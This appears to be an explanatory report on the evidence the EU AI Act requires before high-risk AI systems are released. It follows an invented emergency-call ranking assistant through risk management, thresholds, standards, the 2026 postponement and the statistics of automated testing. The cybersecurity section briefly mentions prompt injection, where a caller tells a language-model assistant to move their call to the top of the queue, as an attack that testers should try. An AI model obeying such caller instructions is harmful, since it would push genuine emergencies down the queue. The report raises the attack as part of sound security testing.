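# Evidence before release for high-risk AI systems: automated tests, human oversight and validation in real use

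## What is pre-deployment evidence, and which AI systems need it?

Pre-deployment evidence is the test results, trial data, documents and arguments assembled before an AI system's release to show whether it is accurate and safe enough for its purpose. A regulator or the company behind the system then decides whether to release it, release it with conditions (for example, only in certain hospitals or only for adult patients), or refuse. Either releasing or refusing can be a mistake, because a faulty system can injure people and withholding a good one leaves them with whatever it would have replaced.

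*Annex 7* of the European Union's AI Act sets out one formal version of this decision. A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products, examines the system. If the system meets the legal requirements, the body issues a certificate and states any conditions on its validity. If it doesn't, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. For many other systems, the company makes the decision itself, with no outside body involved.

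### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

The European Commission's *Article 3* contains the definitions for the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. An employer can also become a provider, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or repurposing an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

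A system's intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind for it, including the context and conditions of that use. Providers state it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so an advertisement can widen it. The law defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a test score is weak evidence of performance until someone has written down what the system is for.

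Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to demonstrate whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the assessment also sets a baseline for judging every later update, consisting of the system's intended purpose and standards of proper functioning. Ferrario therefore wants providers to state the purpose more precisely and in a form that others can test. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the idea, but the need seems hard to dispute, because no test could show that a system had failed at a purpose as vague as "support emergency staff".

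### Which systems are high-risk

A high-risk AI system is one whose use can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. EU law identifies these systems using two lists.

Annex I of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I*, lists product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must also pass a third-party assessment. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery are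 in a separate part of Annex I. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly, and the requirements for evidence come mostly from each sector's own laws.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. The uses include deciding who gets into a school, filtering job applications, scoring a person's creditworthiness and helping officials examine asylum claims. An AI system that works in one of the eight areas but has none of the listed uses is not high-risk under the annex.

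A provider can claim an exemption for a system that has a listed use but poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify. A provider also cannot get the exemption just by promising that a person will check the output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and so does not affect whether that purpose is listed. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There is still time for revisions, since the rules apply from December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*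 (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026.

### Regulation by use and regulation by capability

"High-risk" in EU law thus describes how an AI system is used. The same language model can write a birthday poem or assess an asylum claim, and only the second use triggers the high-risk rules. EU legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Those rules depend on what a model can do.

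The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models of the day. Under the main test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), regulators presume that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not support the presumption. Training compute is a rough stand-in for capability, and the European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks too, for instance because very many people use them.

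The two approaches call for different evidence. The provider of a high-risk system can ask whether it does a stated job well enough, for stated users in stated conditions. A frontier model has no single job, so its developer has to ask the much more open question of what anyone might do with it, including people who mean harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

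One product can fall under both sets of rules. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model needs evidence about the tool's use in recruitment, even if the model's developer has tested the model thoroughly. A general-purpose system can also become high-risk because of how its provider presents it. If the sales material offers it for every kind of task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes those uses.

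### An example: ranking emergency calls

Suppose a company has built an assistant for an emergency call centre. On a busy night, callers who have to wait describe their emergency to an automated voice. The assistant turns their speech into text, estimates how urgent each case is and puts the queue in order. A trained call-taker sees the list, can read the transcript behind each ranking, and can answer any caller first. The company is the provider and the call centre is the deployer. The assistant's intended purpose is to rank waiting callers by urgency, in one regional centre, for trained call-takers who make the final choice.

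Real systems of this general kind exist. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* describes the use of AI in emergency call centres as growing exponentially. Annex III lists the evaluation and classification of emergency calls as a high-risk use. One example in the European Commission's draft guidelines is close to the invented assistant. It flags life-threatening cases in a queue, and the Commission classes it as high-risk even though a human call-taker makes the decision. If the assistant also made diagnoses, it might count as a medical device and come under Annex I instead.

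The Commission considers a tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords to be outside the high-risk use, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. That legal distinction is clear enough, but it does not match the danger exactly, since someone could die if the tool writes "now breathing" when the caller said "not breathing". A sensible call centre would want evidence about that tool as well, whether or not the Act requires any.

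### Accuracy, safety and harm

The European Commission explains that emergency-call systems are on the list because safeguards should ensure they "are accurate, safe and do not discriminate". Accuracy, safety and harm to people are separate matters, and one good test score is not enough to cover all three, because evidence about one may be nearly useless for another.

Accuracy is how often the system is right. For the assistant, it could be the share of calls to which it assigns the correct level of urgency. Someone first has to decide what counts as correct. The standard might be the judgement of experienced dispatchers who hear the same recording, or what the ambulance crew found on arrival, and the two will sometimes disagree. Plain accuracy also gives every error the same weight.

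Safety concerns how often the system fails and how badly. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the simplest version, an analyst takes each kind of failure *i*, multiplies its probability *p* by its severity *s*, and adds up the results:

risk = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

The Act does not prescribe this formula, and a single total can obscure a rare catastrophe among many minor problems. Still, the formula shows why accuracy is not enough. Two versions of the assistant could be equally accurate, but if one tends to rank sprained ankles too high while the other occasionally sends a cardiac arrest to the bottom of the queue, nobody should release the second. To detect this difference, testers have to look specifically for rare and severe failures, because an ordinary sample of calls may contain hardly any.

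Harm is what actually happens to people. Whether a wrong ranking leads to a caller being injured also depends on the call-taker, the ambulance crew and luck. A wrong ranking does no damage if the call-taker notices it at once. A ranking that was right when the assistant made it can still lead to harm if a caller's condition worsens and nobody looks again at the lower end of the list. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" allows for such chains of events because it covers malfunctions that lead to death or serious injury indirectly as well as directly. It also covers breaches of fundamental rights.

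Harm may also fall unequally. The assistant could do well on average and still misjudge callers with a strong accent, a speech impairment or a child's voice. If few callers belong to these groups, their errors will barely change the average. Ferrario describes a related scenario in a hospital emergency department, where a system sorts patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease, which affects older people most, changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains the system every night and adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment and some no longer trust the system. Stable accuracy is not enough to resolve the disagreement, because the same number of errors may now affect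 different patients.

### Four sources of evidence

Automated tests are the cheapest source of evidence. The provider runs the assistant on a fixed set of recorded or artificial calls, and a program compares its rankings with reference answers. A fixed set of test items with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. The developers must not have used these calls to build the system, or the result will overstate how well it performs. Such a test could show how often the assistant agrees with the reference, whether its ranking changes when a different voice speaks the same words, and whether an update broke something that used to work. It can't show how the assistant handles emergencies that nobody thought to include, or what a call-taker does with the ranked list.

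In human evaluation, people test or judge the system. Experienced dispatchers could review its rankings and mark any they consider dangerous, even if they match the reference answers. Actors could play callers who whisper because an attacker is in the house, or who switch languages mid-sentence. Call-takers could work a simulated shift with the assistant, which might expose a confusing screen or a warning that everyone overlooks. However, these participants are not members of the public making real calls, and they know they are in a test.

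Human oversight is a safeguard in which a person supervises a system in use and can reject its output or stop it. It is easy to confuse with human evaluation, which also involves a person but is a way of measuring the system. In the example, the overseer is the call-taker who can answer any caller first. Having this person there is not evidence that the assistant is safe, because a tired call-taker with a full queue may simply answer whoever is at the top. The tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it is called automation bias.

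Call-takers' oversight therefore needs to be measured. Researchers could insert wrong rankings into a simulated shift, then count how many the call-takers correct and how many correct rankings they wrongly change. Oversight provides evidence only after it has been measured, and that evidence is about the assistant and the call-taker working together. Records from daily use are harder to interpret, because if call-takers almost never change the order, the assistant may be excellent or they may have stopped checking.

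Field validation measures performance in the real setting with real users. It can begin before full release. EU law allows "testing in real-world conditions", a temporary trial outside the laboratory that does not yet count as putting the system on the market. After release, field validation continues as post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews data from use according to a plan. In the call centre, a trial could show what happens on bad phone lines, during a storm when hundreds of people ring about the same fallen trees, or after some months, when the staff have grown used to the list. Of the four sources, only field validation can show what happened to the callers.

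If a caller whom the assistant ranked low dies, investigators still have to work out whether a faster answer would have saved that person. They need a comparison, such as similar calls that staff handled without the assistant. A trial with live callers also exposes them to any faults the earlier tests missed. A cautious first step is to have the assistant rank real calls while staff work as before, without seeing its list. This protects the callers but doesn't show how call-takers react to the ranking, which a later trial has to test.

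## What must a provider show before release under the EU AI Act?

For the conformity assessment, a provider must assemble a file of evidence about its system, mainly to meet the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current wording with the latest changes marked. Some duties require test results, and others require descriptions or written procedures. None of them applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them.

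### Risks, tests and thresholds

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must list the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimate how serious they are. It must remove the risks it can by changing the design, add safeguards against the rest, and tell deployers what they need to know about the risks that remain. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall.

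For the emergency-call assistant, the central document would be a register of hazards. One entry might cover stroke patients, whose slurred speech the assistant could mistake for drunkenness. The entry would give the estimated probability and severity, the remedy (perhaps sending any call with unclear speech straight to a call-taker) and a test showing that the remedy works. An entry on misuse might cover a call centre that cuts its night staff because the assistant seems to be working well. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

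Testing has to take place before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity to measure, and a threshold is the value it has to reach. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a limit on how often a failure may happen. The company behind the assistant might choose this one:

Pr(call ranked in the lower half of the queue | call is life-threatening) ≤ 0.001

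No more than one in a thousand life-threatening calls may end up in the lower half of the queue. The evidence would be a test report giving this threshold, the date the company set it, the calls in the test, the result and its margin of error.

The figure of 0.001 is invented. The Act sets no accuracy figure for any use, and the 2026 amendments added none, so the company could have chosen 0.01 instead. In a region with 2,000 life-threatening calls a year, a limit of 0.001 would allow two of them to be placed in the lower half of the queue, and a limit of 0.01 would allow twenty. The choice of metric can matter even more. If 2% of all calls are life-threatening, an assistant that misjudges all of them but gets every other call right is 98% accurate and would pass a test that required 95%.

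Leaving numerical limits out of the Act makes sense because high-risk uses range from marking exams to assessing asylum claims, and a limit that is strict for one use would be dangerously lax or unattainable for another. Even for emergency calls, the right limit depends on the alternative. If callers currently wait in order of arrival, an assistant that misplaces one cardiac arrest in a hundred in the queue may still save lives. A number in the law would also go out of date as the technology improved, and providers would have little reason to do better than the minimum.

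However, the provider sets its own pass mark and has a financial interest in meeting it. Fixing the threshold in advance stops the provider from relaxing it after a bad test, but the Act does not require the provider to register it with anyone. The provider could run informal trials, see that the assistant misplaces 0.8% of life-threatening calls, and then formally adopt a limit of 1%. Two companies selling the same kind of assistant could also choose different metrics, which would make them hard for a call centre to compare. The main restraint is that the provider must explain in writing why its metrics are appropriate, and an authority can later reject the explanation. For most Annex III systems, though, nobody outside the company has to read that explanation before release.

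The objection seems right for narrow uses. A single minimum for the whole Act would be arbitrary, but dispatchers and emergency doctors could probably agree on one for ranking calls.

### Data, documents and instructions

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. For a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, calls from one large city would be poor evidence for a rural region with different accents and emergencies. To meet these requirements, the provider could record where its calls came from, who labelled their urgency, how it settled disagreements over the labels and which kinds of callers are scarce. It could also report test results for each age group, accent and level of phone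 line quality, with enough calls in each group to make the results reliable. If the provider uses a ready-made model and does no training itself, the main data rules apply only to its test data.

Checking for unequal treatment may require sensitive data, such as callers' ethnic origin or health. The Omnibus moved the rule on using such data into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. A provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data if it cannot find and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from third parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

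Article 11 requires the provider to compile the evidence into technical documentation, and Annex IV sets the minimum contents. These include the system's design, its data, its risk management, the test procedures and metrics, and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. An authority must be able to judge from the documentation whether the system complies. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, but they still have to do the tests. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the simplified form is now also available to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

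Article 12 requires the system to keep automatic logs. For every call, the assistant's log could record the software version, the time, the ranking and whether a call-taker changed the order. Good evidence would be a demonstration that an investigator can reconstruct from the log what the assistant did with a single call.

Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, describe circumstances that could lower it, and explain the arrangements for human oversight under Article 14. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for particular groups of people. A useful entry would state that the assistant put 2 of 4,000 life-threatening test calls in the lower half of the queue, that it did worse on poor mobile connections, and that the test included no callers under ten. "97% accurate" alone would not be enough. With the fuller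 entry, a call centre could judge whether the test calls resembled its own, and later compare its results with the declared ones.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. To show accuracy, the provider can reuse its Article 9 test reports, and it is again free to decide what level is appropriate.

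Robustness is the ability to keep working when something goes wrong. Testers could add traffic noise to the recordings or delete words from the transcripts, then measure how much the rankings change. They could also switch off the speech-to-text service during a simulated shift and check that waiting calls revert to order of arrival instead of disappearing from the screen. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also deal with feedback loops. For example, an assistant that learned from the order in which staff answered calls would learn partly from its own earlier rankings.

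Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or crafting inputs that fool the model. A caller might discover a phrase that sends any call to the top of the queue or, if the assistant runs on a language model, simply tell it to move the call there. The evidence would be a report by people who tried such attacks, listing which ones succeeded and what the company then changed. The Omnibus also amended the Act so that a system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

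### Quality management

Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for design, testing, data, changes to the system and record-keeping, and to make clear who is responsible for what. An assessor would want to see the procedures and evidence that staff follow them, such as the minutes of a meeting where someone blocked an update because it failed a test. A small provider can have simpler arrangements, as long as they are rigorous enough for its system to comply.

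Good procedures make it less likely that a known fault reaches users, but they do not replace test results, because a well-run company can still build an assistant that ranks calls badly.

### What an assessor would ask

The legal text leaves much open to interpretation. To make it usable, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The team consisted of researchers in Pisa and staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their example is a system that extracts information from CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist from which human recruiters choose. The system uses another company's language model without further training.

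To answer the question about the missing numbers, the provider has to state which metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set and why they are appropriate. It also has to state which alternatives it considered, how experiments informed the choice, and what risks the choice carries. For a further question, it has to explain how it makes sure that the thresholds remain appropriate in real conditions. These questions are hard to answer in recruitment, because there is no agreed correct score for an applicant. If a provider tests its system against past hiring decisions, it measures how well the system imitates the recruiters who made them.

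To answer other questions about such assumptions, the provider has to explain which features of a CV it treats as signs of future performance, and whether its picture of a "successful" candidate repeats old patterns of exclusion. It must also show that the test sample is large enough to yield reliable results for each group of applicants. As evidence, Punzi and colleagues suggest ablation tests, in which the tester removes one item from a CV and sees how the score changes. The same method would suit the emergency-call assistant. Testers could have an actor calmly read the words from a recording of a screaming caller, then see whether the call drops down the queue.

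The questions are demanding, but they have no official status and no pass marks. A provider could answer all 488 in good faith and still be wrong about its system. The team has not yet evaluated the toolkit in user studies.

The paper's most worrying point is that a provider building on someone else's model is legally responsible for the whole system but may be unable to get the evidence it needs. The model's developer has to give its customers only high-level documentation, while the fuller account of training methods and design choices goes to the authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers largely follows the same division. The provider can examine some of an open model's internal workings itself, but for a closed model it depends on outside tests and whatever the developer agrees to share.

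Under the Act, the two companies are expected to settle this in a written agreement. The Act also provides for voluntary template terms from the EU's AI Office, which has not yet published them. A small company negotiating with a large model developer may get little of what it asks for. For the call assistant, it should at least insist on advance notice of changes to the model. Otherwise the developer could replace the model without warning, and the test report would no longer describe the system in use.

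### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards could remove some of this uncertainty. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard against the Act and, if the text reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may ignore a standard, but they must then show that their own method is good enough.

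The standards are very late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to a research note from the European Parliament. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The measures let a draft skip the final vote if the earlier vote was positive.

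So far, one standard has been published and listed in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of this standard, which covers quality management, in July. The legal benefit came only with the listing, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" seems overstated. EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17, so the company behind the call assistant could follow it fully and still have no recognised way to decide how many misplaced emergencies are too many.

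The other standards were still in development in late October, including the one on cybersecurity, which was a draft in July (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026). The European Commission's request covers Articles 9 to 15, so standards on testing and accuracy are due as well. Until the Commission lists the standards, a provider that follows a draft gets no presumption of compliance, and the text may still change. Even the finished versions will probably not supply the missing numbers, because a standard for every kind of high-risk system can hardly set one error rate for all of them. A standard could still require a sound method for choosing and justifying a threshold.

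Whoever writes that method will greatly influence what counts as enough evidence, so the drafting is a public matter even though it takes place in private organisations. In a notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how these organisations work.

### The postponement

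The Omnibus delayed the duties mainly because the standards were missing. It moved the start of the Annex III duties back sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start of the Annex I duties back twelve months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Sources give different dates for when legislators adopted the change. The European Parliament's research note gives 29 May 2026, which cannot be right because Parliament had not yet voted. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote on 16 June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The law firm Cooley (2026) dates the final adoption to 29 June. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July, when it was signed, and published it on 24 July.

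In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council argue that the added costs of starting on time would have outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date. Standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise the system. Companies would have had to guess what evidence was sufficient, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same file differently. Small companies have the most to gain from clear standards because they can least afford to commission their own legal and technical analysis. In *European AI Standards*, a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

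The first argument against the delay is that, for sixteen more months, companies can sell software that judges people, for example by filtering job applicants or ranking emergency calls, without preparing the file that the Act requires. Companies don't need the missing standard to list hazards, test on representative data or tell customers the error rate. The delay also rewards lateness, because the standards organisations missed their deadlines and the industry they serve got more time.

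Many systems will also escape the duties for much longer. If a provider lawfully places even one unit of a system on the market before the start date, it can go on selling the same type and model afterwards with no new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. Postponing the start date enlarges this group of exempt systems. The call assistant would need no file if the company released it in November 2027, but a complete one if the release came in January 2028. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions may lapse with the next big update. But the rule also gives providers a reason to put off improvements or to describe a major change as a minor one. Orrick notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That deadline would cover the assistant if a public authority runs the call centre, but not a recruitment tool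 for private employers.

The shortage of standards justified some delay to the formal assessment. It is a much weaker argument for exempting systems already on sale, because their providers could have used the extra months to write the technical documentation.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, reported that the Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which let companies plan and prevent a late standard from delaying the duties. If the accuracy standard is still missing in December 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have to choose and defend their thresholds without it.

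## What can automated tests establish, and with what certainty?

A provider that has to choose and defend its own thresholds will usually start with automated tests, the cheapest source of evidence. The score is good evidence of how often the system handles the test items correctly. Testers can only infer how well the system will do on other items, and the strength of that inference depends on how they chose the test items and how many they used. For rare and fatal errors, a convincing test can require more items than anyone can collect.

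### How an automated test works

Before choosing any items, the tester should write down the test's purpose and define what it has to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, starts with this step in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. For the emergency-call assistant, the definition might be "agreement with experienced dispatchers on the urgency of calls in this region". The items could then be 1,000 recorded calls, each with an urgency level that a panel of dispatchers has agreed on.

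The tester runs the assistant on every call and records the settings, including the software version, the instructions to any language model inside the system, and how long that model may reason before it answers. Reasoning time alone can change the result a great deal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave leading models groups of four closely related simple questions and repeated each question several times. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a 63.1% chance of answering a whole group correctly on every attempt at low reasoning effort, and an 80.5% chance at high effort. If a provider tests a system at high effort but sells it at low effort to save money, the test results don't establish how well the sold version performs.

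Scoring is simple if the output is a level of urgency, because a program can compare it with the reference answer. If the output is free text, such as a summary of the call, testers often have another language model grade it. The grader makes mistakes too, so the International Network wants evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

Raw agreement is misleading because some of it occurs by chance. If a grader and a dispatcher each accept 90% of the summaries at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for this. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores used to decide on release or legal compliance. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on testing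 AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and found no chance-corrected statistic in 26 of them. Caban chose the papers to cover known failings, so the share in the whole field may differ.

The kind of grading mistake a tester looks for also matters. Kelly and colleagues had one model grade the answers and a second re-examine those marked wrong. About 3% of these were possibly correct. The audit could not reveal wrong answers that the grader had accepted, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

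### The case for automated tests

Once a provider has the recordings and reference answers, rerunning the test takes little more than computing time. The provider can therefore repeat it after every update, whereas a trial with call-takers might happen once a year. Using the same calls and scoring rule for every version also makes small differences between versions easier to detect.

Suppose the old version of the assistant gets 90% of 1,000 calls right and the new one gets 91%. If the versions were tested on different calls, this 1-point gain could easily be luck, because its margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. Testing both versions on the same calls lets the tester count what changed. If the new version corrects 14 old errors and makes 4 new ones, the margin of error is only about 0.8 points, so the gain is probably real. The tester can also listen to the four calls with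 new errors, and should block the update if one of them is a cardiac arrest placed at the bottom of the queue.

The strongest argument for automated tests is that they can cover situations too dangerous to try on people. It would be unethical to leave a stroke patient waiting to see what the assistant does, but a tester can replay a recorded stroke call a hundred times with different background noise. Developers of driving systems use simulation for the same reason. Testers can also include far more emergencies than normally occur. If 2% of calls are life-threatening, an ordinary sample of 1,000 contains about 20, while a purpose-built test set could contain 1,000.

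Failures in such a test are easier to interpret than successes. If the assistant repeatedly puts the same recorded heart attack last, that is enough to conclude, without statistics, that it can fail in this way.

### How precise is a score?

For a system that gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a system is correct on 90% of 1,000 calls, the margin of error is 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. The "95%" means that if many testers each drew their own 1,000 calls and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

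If 50 of the calls came from children and the assistant got 45 of them right, the score is again 90%, but the margin is 8.3 points. The formula is also unreliable for so few calls. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 78.6% to 95.7%, so the assistant might misjudge anywhere from about 4% to 21% of children's calls. The tester would need about 860 calls from children to bring the margin down to 2 points, and four times as many for a 1-point margin. A provider that wants to report results for each age group, accent and type of phone line has to plan for this when it collects the recordings. It should also expect about one in twenty of its intervals to miss the true rate.

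### Rare failures and the rule of three

A test with no failures at all does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the assistant puts a life-threatening call in the lower half of the queue with probability *p*, and the tester tries *n* independent life-threatening calls. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

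(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 calls without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 calls without a failure, and every failure raises the number:

| Failures in the test | Calls needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Calls needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
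|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The invented company in the earlier example set a limit of 1 in 1,000 and then reported 2 failures in 4,000 life-threatening calls. The observed rate is half the limit, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.6 in 1,000, so the test does not show that the assistant meets the limit. In a region with 2,000 life-threatening calls a year, collecting 3,000 calls would take eighteen months and collecting 30,000 would take fifteen years. The company would have to pool recordings from many regions or add artificial ones.

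A good system can also fail such a test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000, would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 calls.

The rule of three depends on several assumptions, and breaking any of them usually makes the true bound worse:

- **The trials are independent.** Suppose the company makes 30,000 calls by having 100 artificial voices read each of 300 transcripts. If the assistant misunderstands a transcript in one voice, it will probably do so in others. A common approximation divides the number of calls by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each transcript and *ρ* the correlation between their results. With *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 30,000 calls are worth about 2,750, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09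 to 0.20 between closely related questions, so 0.1 is not a pessimistic guess.
- **The calls are a random sample of those the assistant will receive.** Calls from one region support a bound for that region only.
- **The scoring catches every failure.** If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.
- **The system and its surroundings stay the same.** A new language model inside the assistant, or a new disease among the callers, weakens the old result.
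- **The company does not repeat the test until it passes.** If it finds a failure and corrects it, the count has to start again with new calls.

### The items in the test and the wider class

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a statistical report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two things a benchmark score can refer to. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed items in the test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the items of the same kind that the test could have contained.

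Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have very different margins of error. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same recording, its benchmark accuracy on the 1,000 calls is exactly 90%, with no margin of error. The interval from 88.1% to 91.9% applies to its generalised accuracy, because another 1,000 calls might have been easier or harder. A regulator will nearly always want to know the generalised accuracy, because the assistant will be used on calls outside the test set.

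Keller and colleagues estimate it with generalised linear mixed models, a standard method in other sciences that few AI testers use. In a simple version, the probability *p* that system *i* answers item *j* correctly depends on the system's ability *a* and the item's difficulty *d*:

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ

The analyst assumes that the test items' difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread from the results. A system's generalised accuracy is its average chance of success over this distribution, so it also covers items that nobody has written.

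The team tried this on 22 leading language models and three widely used benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower margins of error. NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who chose the higher scorer of such a pair would have no good reason to expect better results on new questions.

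The method can also separate variation across repeated attempts at the same question from variation between questions, both of which an average hides. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more between questions than on the argument task. The method also helps to find bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

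The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions about the data, only some of which an analyst can check. The results also apply only to items like those in the test. If every recording came over a clear phone line, "similar calls" means calls over clear lines, and no statistical model can estimate from those recordings how well the assistant works over a bad one.

### NIST's draft guidance and its critics

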